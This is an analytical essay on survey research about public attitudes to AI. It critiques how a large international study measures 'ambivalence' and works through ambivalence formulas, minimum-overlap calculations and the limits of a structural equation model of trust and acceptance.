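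In the United States, Pew has asked about concern and excitement about AI since 2021, when 37 percent of adults were more concerned than excited. In a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of the increase in concern had happened by 2025, when half of Americans were more concerned. However, Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern is still rising among young adults.

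## What the study means by ambivalence

Gillespie and colleagues use the word "ambivalence" to sum up the public's attitude to AI. They argue that people find AI useful but are less sure that it is safe or good for society. People therefore accept it cautiously, hesitate to trust it, and feel both hope and worry.

The main evidence for this is a set of nine questions about whether AI systems are trustworthy. On average, 65 percent of respondents agree that AI is technically able (accurate, reliable and helpful), but only 52 percent agree that it is safe and ethical to use. The same pattern appears across countries. In Finland, half of respondents think AI provides a helpful service and a third think it is safe and secure. Even in Egypt, where trust is high, the figures are 83 and 72 percent.

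These averages don't show how many people hold both halves of the view. If 65 percent think AI is able and 52 percent think it is safe, at least 13 percent think it is able without agreeing that it is safe. That share could be as high as 48 percent if everyone who doesn't agree that AI is safe still thinks it is able. Many of the others may rate AI well on both counts and slightly better on ability.

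### Caution as a reasonable response

Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit. They say it can be "appropriate rational caution", given how organisations use AI, how well governments regulate it and how little most people know about it. In an endnote, they add that ambivalence is normal while a powerful technology is new and its safeguards are still developing.

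This is a useful reminder that more trust is not always better, since people who trust an unreliable system are worse off than people who doubt it. But whether caution is rational depends on how safe AI systems are, and the survey measured only people's opinions about that. Many respondents had little information to base a judgment on, as 83 percent across the 47 countries did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Being wary of something one doesn't understand may be sensible, but it is different from having weighed the safeguards and found them inadequate.

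Expert opinion is one possible standard for judging the public's views of AI. Brauner and colleagues' *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that experts and the public differ in the risks, benefits and value they see in AI, but this difference doesn't show which group is right.

### Divided opinion, neutral answers and mixed feelings

The 2025 report uses "ambivalence" in three senses, one of which is disagreement within a population. The executive summary cites "divided opinion" in advanced economies as evidence of public ambivalence, because almost equal shares of respondents chose benefits and risks. But the same split would appear if half the population loved AI and half hated it, even if no individual felt ambivalent.

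Gillespie and colleagues also use "ambivalent" for people who choose the middle of a scale. They apply it to the 19 percent of respondents who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI, then add this group to the 35 percent who were unwilling and call the combined 54 percent "wary". Some of the 19 percent may have no opinion, and others may think it depends on the system, so "wary" is a guess about what they meant. In its launch release, Melbourne Business School said that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", but this is true of only 35 percent. The team similarly takes "moderate" acceptance of AI as a sign of some ambivalence.

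Finally, the report uses the word in its psychological sense, to mean mixed feelings within one person. *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, a study of attitudes to robots, distinguishes ambivalent people, who have conflicting positive and negative evaluations of the same thing, from neutral people, who have no strong evaluation either way. The distinction matters because people take longer to evaluate things they are highly ambivalent about, and report more negative feelings when they have to evaluate them.

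### Measuring ambivalence in one person

Psychologists measure ambivalence by asking about the good and the bad separately. In *The path of ambivalence*, an experiment that tracked the movements of a computer mouse, participants rated how positive they felt about something while ignoring its negative side, and how negative they felt while ignoring its positive side. A common way of combining two such ratings is a formula from Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995):

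ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive evaluation and N the strength of the negative one. The first part of the formula is their average, so it rises when feelings are strong. The second part subtracts the difference between them, so the score falls when one is much stronger than the other. The table applies the formula to four imaginary people who rate AI from 1 to 5.

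| Person | P | N | Ambivalence | Likely answer to the benefit-risk question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feelings both ways | 4 | 4 | 4 | Balanced |
| Mild feelings both ways | 2 | 2 | 2 | Balanced |
| Pure enthusiast | 5 | 1 | −1 | Benefits strongly outweigh |
| Enthusiast with serious doubts | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | Benefits slightly outweigh |

The first two people could both say that benefits and risks are balanced, although one is torn and the other is close to indifferent. Priester and Petty (1996) similarly note that a neutral mark on a scale from negative to positive would hide most of Hamlet's conflict about suicide. The enthusiast with serious doubts is more ambivalent than the person with mild feelings but would not choose "balanced". The share of people who are ambivalent could therefore be higher or lower than the 26 percent who chose that answer in the KPMG survey.

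The formula is equivalent to three times the weaker evaluation minus the stronger one, all divided by two, so the score depends mainly on the weaker side. Someone who gives both sides the lowest rating scores 1, which is higher than the pure enthusiast's score, so a low score indicates one-sidedness rather than indifference.

Researchers also have to calculate ambivalence for each person before taking an average. *An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship*, a study of ambivalence about various topics, reported an average positive rating of 1.68 and an average negative rating of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 3. Applying the formula to those averages gives 0.50, but the average of the participants' own scores was −0.28. People who lean strongly in opposite directions cancel each other out in the averages, which makes the group look more ambivalent than its members are.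 For the same reason, we can't work out how ambivalent Americans or Nigerians are from their countries' average ratings of benefits and risks. The KPMG survey collected both sets of ratings from each respondent, so the team could calculate individual scores, but the 2025 report doesn't include any.

### What the published totals prove

Even without individual scores, the totals give a minimum for the share of people who hold two views at once. Suppose 83 percent of a group expect a benefit and 79 percent are concerned about a risk. Then 17 percent don't expect the benefit and 21 percent aren't concerned about the risk. Together they make up at most 38 percent of the group, so at least 62 percent hold both views.

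Both headline figures are averages, so this minimum applies to the average pairing of one benefit with one risk. It falls to about 61 percent when calculated from the individual items instead of the rounded headline figures. The minimum is higher for the most widely shared views. Since 89 percent expect less repetitive work and 85 percent are concerned about cybersecurity, at least 74 percent must hold both views. For increased fairness and biased treatment, the least common benefit and risk, the minimum is 42 percent.

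This is good evidence that the public isn't split between people who see only benefits and people who see only risks. It is much weaker evidence of inner conflict, because a "moderate" answer is enough for someone to be counted on both lists. People can also believe that AI saves time and spreads misinformation without feeling torn, just as they can think that cars are both useful and dangerous. *The path of ambivalence* asked participants directly how far they experienced conflicting thoughts or feelings, but the KPMG results contain no comparable question.

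The questions on emotions come closer to measuring ambivalence. Respondents rated how optimistic, worried and excited they felt about AI, and the percentages below include everyone who answered "moderately" or higher. The last column is calculated from the totals.

| Respondents | Optimistic (%) | Worried (%) | Excited (%) | Both optimistic and worried (possible range, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 countries | 68 | 61 | 60 | 29 to 61 |
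| Advanced economies | 61 | 64 | 51 | 25 to 61 |
| Emerging economies | 82 | 56 | 74 | 38 to 56 |

Gillespie and colleagues write that "most people feel both optimistic and worried about AI". That could be true, but the totals for optimism and worry show only that at least 29 percent feel both. If the two feelings were unrelated, about 41 percent would have both. The true figure may be lower, since optimists are probably less likely to worry. Similarly, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who saw more benefit in a technology tended to see less risk in it.

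The authors also say that optimism and worry coexist particularly in advanced economies. Nearly equal numbers of people there are optimistic and worried, but that doesn't show how many are both. The minimum overlap is larger in emerging economies, where so many people are optimistic that a good share of the worried must be optimistic too.

Positive and negative feelings about AI can increase at the same time in a country. In South Korea, the share of people who felt excited about AI rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, while average worry rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

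### Why people accept AI despite their concerns

To find out which attitudes go with trust and acceptance, the team used a structural equation model, which simultaneously estimates how strongly several attitudes are related. The model covers all four kinds of AI and has four main predictors: expected benefits, concern about risks, AI literacy, and views of institutions. The institutional predictor combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in organisations to use AI in the public interest.

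The coefficients are standardised, so they can be compared. A coefficient of .23 for benefits means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on expected benefits, but the same on the other predictors, scores on average .23 standard deviations higher on trust.

| Predictor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of institutions | .62 | .17 | .44 |
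| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Concern about risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

Each total in the last column is the direct link plus the link through trust. Trust has a coefficient of .43 for acceptance, so the total for benefits is .22 + (.23 × .43), or about .32. For concern about risks, it is −.05 + (−.08 × .43), or about −.08. Acceptance is about four times as strongly linked to expected benefits as to concern about risks. Gillespie and colleagues think this helps explain why people accept and use AI despite their worries.

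The model accounts for 79 percent of the variation in trust and 72 percent of the variation in acceptance, but it is based on answers people gave on one occasion. The study calls the predictors "drivers" and refers to their "influence", although its appendix says that causality "cannot and should not be inferred". People who already trust AI may expect more from it and think better of the institutions behind it.

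Response habits could explain part of the contrast between benefits and risks. People who tend to choose high answers will report high expectations, high trust and high concern. This makes the positive link between benefits and trust look stronger, and any negative link between concern and trust look weaker.

One of the items on safeguards is whether there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. This is close to asking about trust itself, so it probably inflates the coefficient of .62. Concern about risks might also reduce trust indirectly, by making people doubt that institutions can control AI. The −.08 would leave out this effect, because the model holds views of institutions constant when it estimates the link between concern and trust.

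The study's conclusion about use goes beyond its model, which predicts only trust and acceptance. The study separately reports a moderate correlation of about 0.4 between benefits and use, but some people may use AI because they feel they have to. Half of employees say they fear being left behind if they don't use it.

The 17 countries with data for both 2022 and 2024 present a further difficulty. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent, and the share who consider it trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent. Yet expected benefits held steady in most of these countries, and the overall averages for the adequacy of safeguards and self-reported knowledge of AI did not change. Concern about risks barely rose, and because its coefficient is only −.08, so small a rise would predict almost no fall in trust.

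The missing factor could be confidence in the organisations that use AI, but no comparison with 2022 has been published. General worry about AI, which rose sharply and is not in the model, could also be a factor. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because worry and willingness to rely on AI both fell in China. A model of how people differ at one time seems poorly suited to explaining why a whole population's attitudes change.

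### How other researchers measure mixed attitudes

Independent research supports the idea that benefits can matter a great deal to people who are aware of the risks. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* (2026), a survey experiment, presented people with different kinds of risk from generative AI. When the risks were ethical, such as bias and loss of privacy, people who saw more risk of ethical conflict were less accepting of the technology, while those who found it useful and easy to use were still more accepting. This second link was stronger than when the risks concerned social welfare. The experiment varied the risks people read about, not the benefits, so the link between usefulness and acceptance is still a correlation. The results do suggest that the relative weight of benefits and risks depends on which risk people have in mind. A single coefficient for all 13 risks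 in the KPMG survey can't show this variation.

Attitudes also depend on what AI is used for. Brauner and colleagues' *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines how the public trades off benefits and risks, both across individuals and across projections of what AI might do. Worried people may trust AI only slightly less than others do, as in the KPMG model, even if everyone judges a risky use much more harshly than a safe one. In the KPMG survey, healthcare AI was the most trusted of the four kinds in 42 of the 47 countries, and 52 percent of respondents were willing to trust it, compared with 42 percent for human resources AI.

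Several studies also find that positive and negative attitudes to AI are separate. The *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, developed with answers from 604 people in the United States, has one eight-item scale for positive attitudes and another for negative ones. Statistical analysis indicated that these are distinct attitudes rather than opposite ends of one scale. *Conditional Values* describes similar results from Schepman and Rodway, who later linked positive attitudes to trust in general and negative ones to distrust of corporations. If the two have different sources, reassuring people about companies might reduce their objections to AI without making them more enthusiastic.

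Separate scales for benefits and risks make it possible to measure ambivalence, but response habits can still distort the results. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a study from China, measures perceived benefits and risks with two sets of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Anyone who tends to agree with statements in general would score high on both and look ambivalent.

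Other researchers use the word as loosely as the 2025 report does. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 5,255 survey respondents into groups with similar answers and calls the smallest group "AI Ambivalent". This group is the most favorable to AI. In it, 44 percent are more excited than concerned, and 46 to 63 percent, depending on the risk, have little or no concern. The label refers to the group's widely scattered answers and apparent uncertainty. But a group's answers can be scattered because its members disagree with one another, even if none of them has mixed feelings.

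Interviews provide more direct evidence about individuals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* (2026), based on interviews with users of the company's AI system Claude, reports that hope and alarm mostly coexisted within each person instead of dividing people into camps. One user, for example, saved time by having AI review contracts but was afraid of losing an ability in the process. The interviewees had chosen to use an AI product and to talk to its maker about it, so we can't infer from them how common such feelings are among the public. But the interviews can show whether a person's hopes and fears are about the same thing, which the KPMG percentages don't. This user's fear came from the same use of AI that saved time, whereas a survey respondent who looks forward to better cancer diagnosis and worries about deepfakes may feel no conflict.
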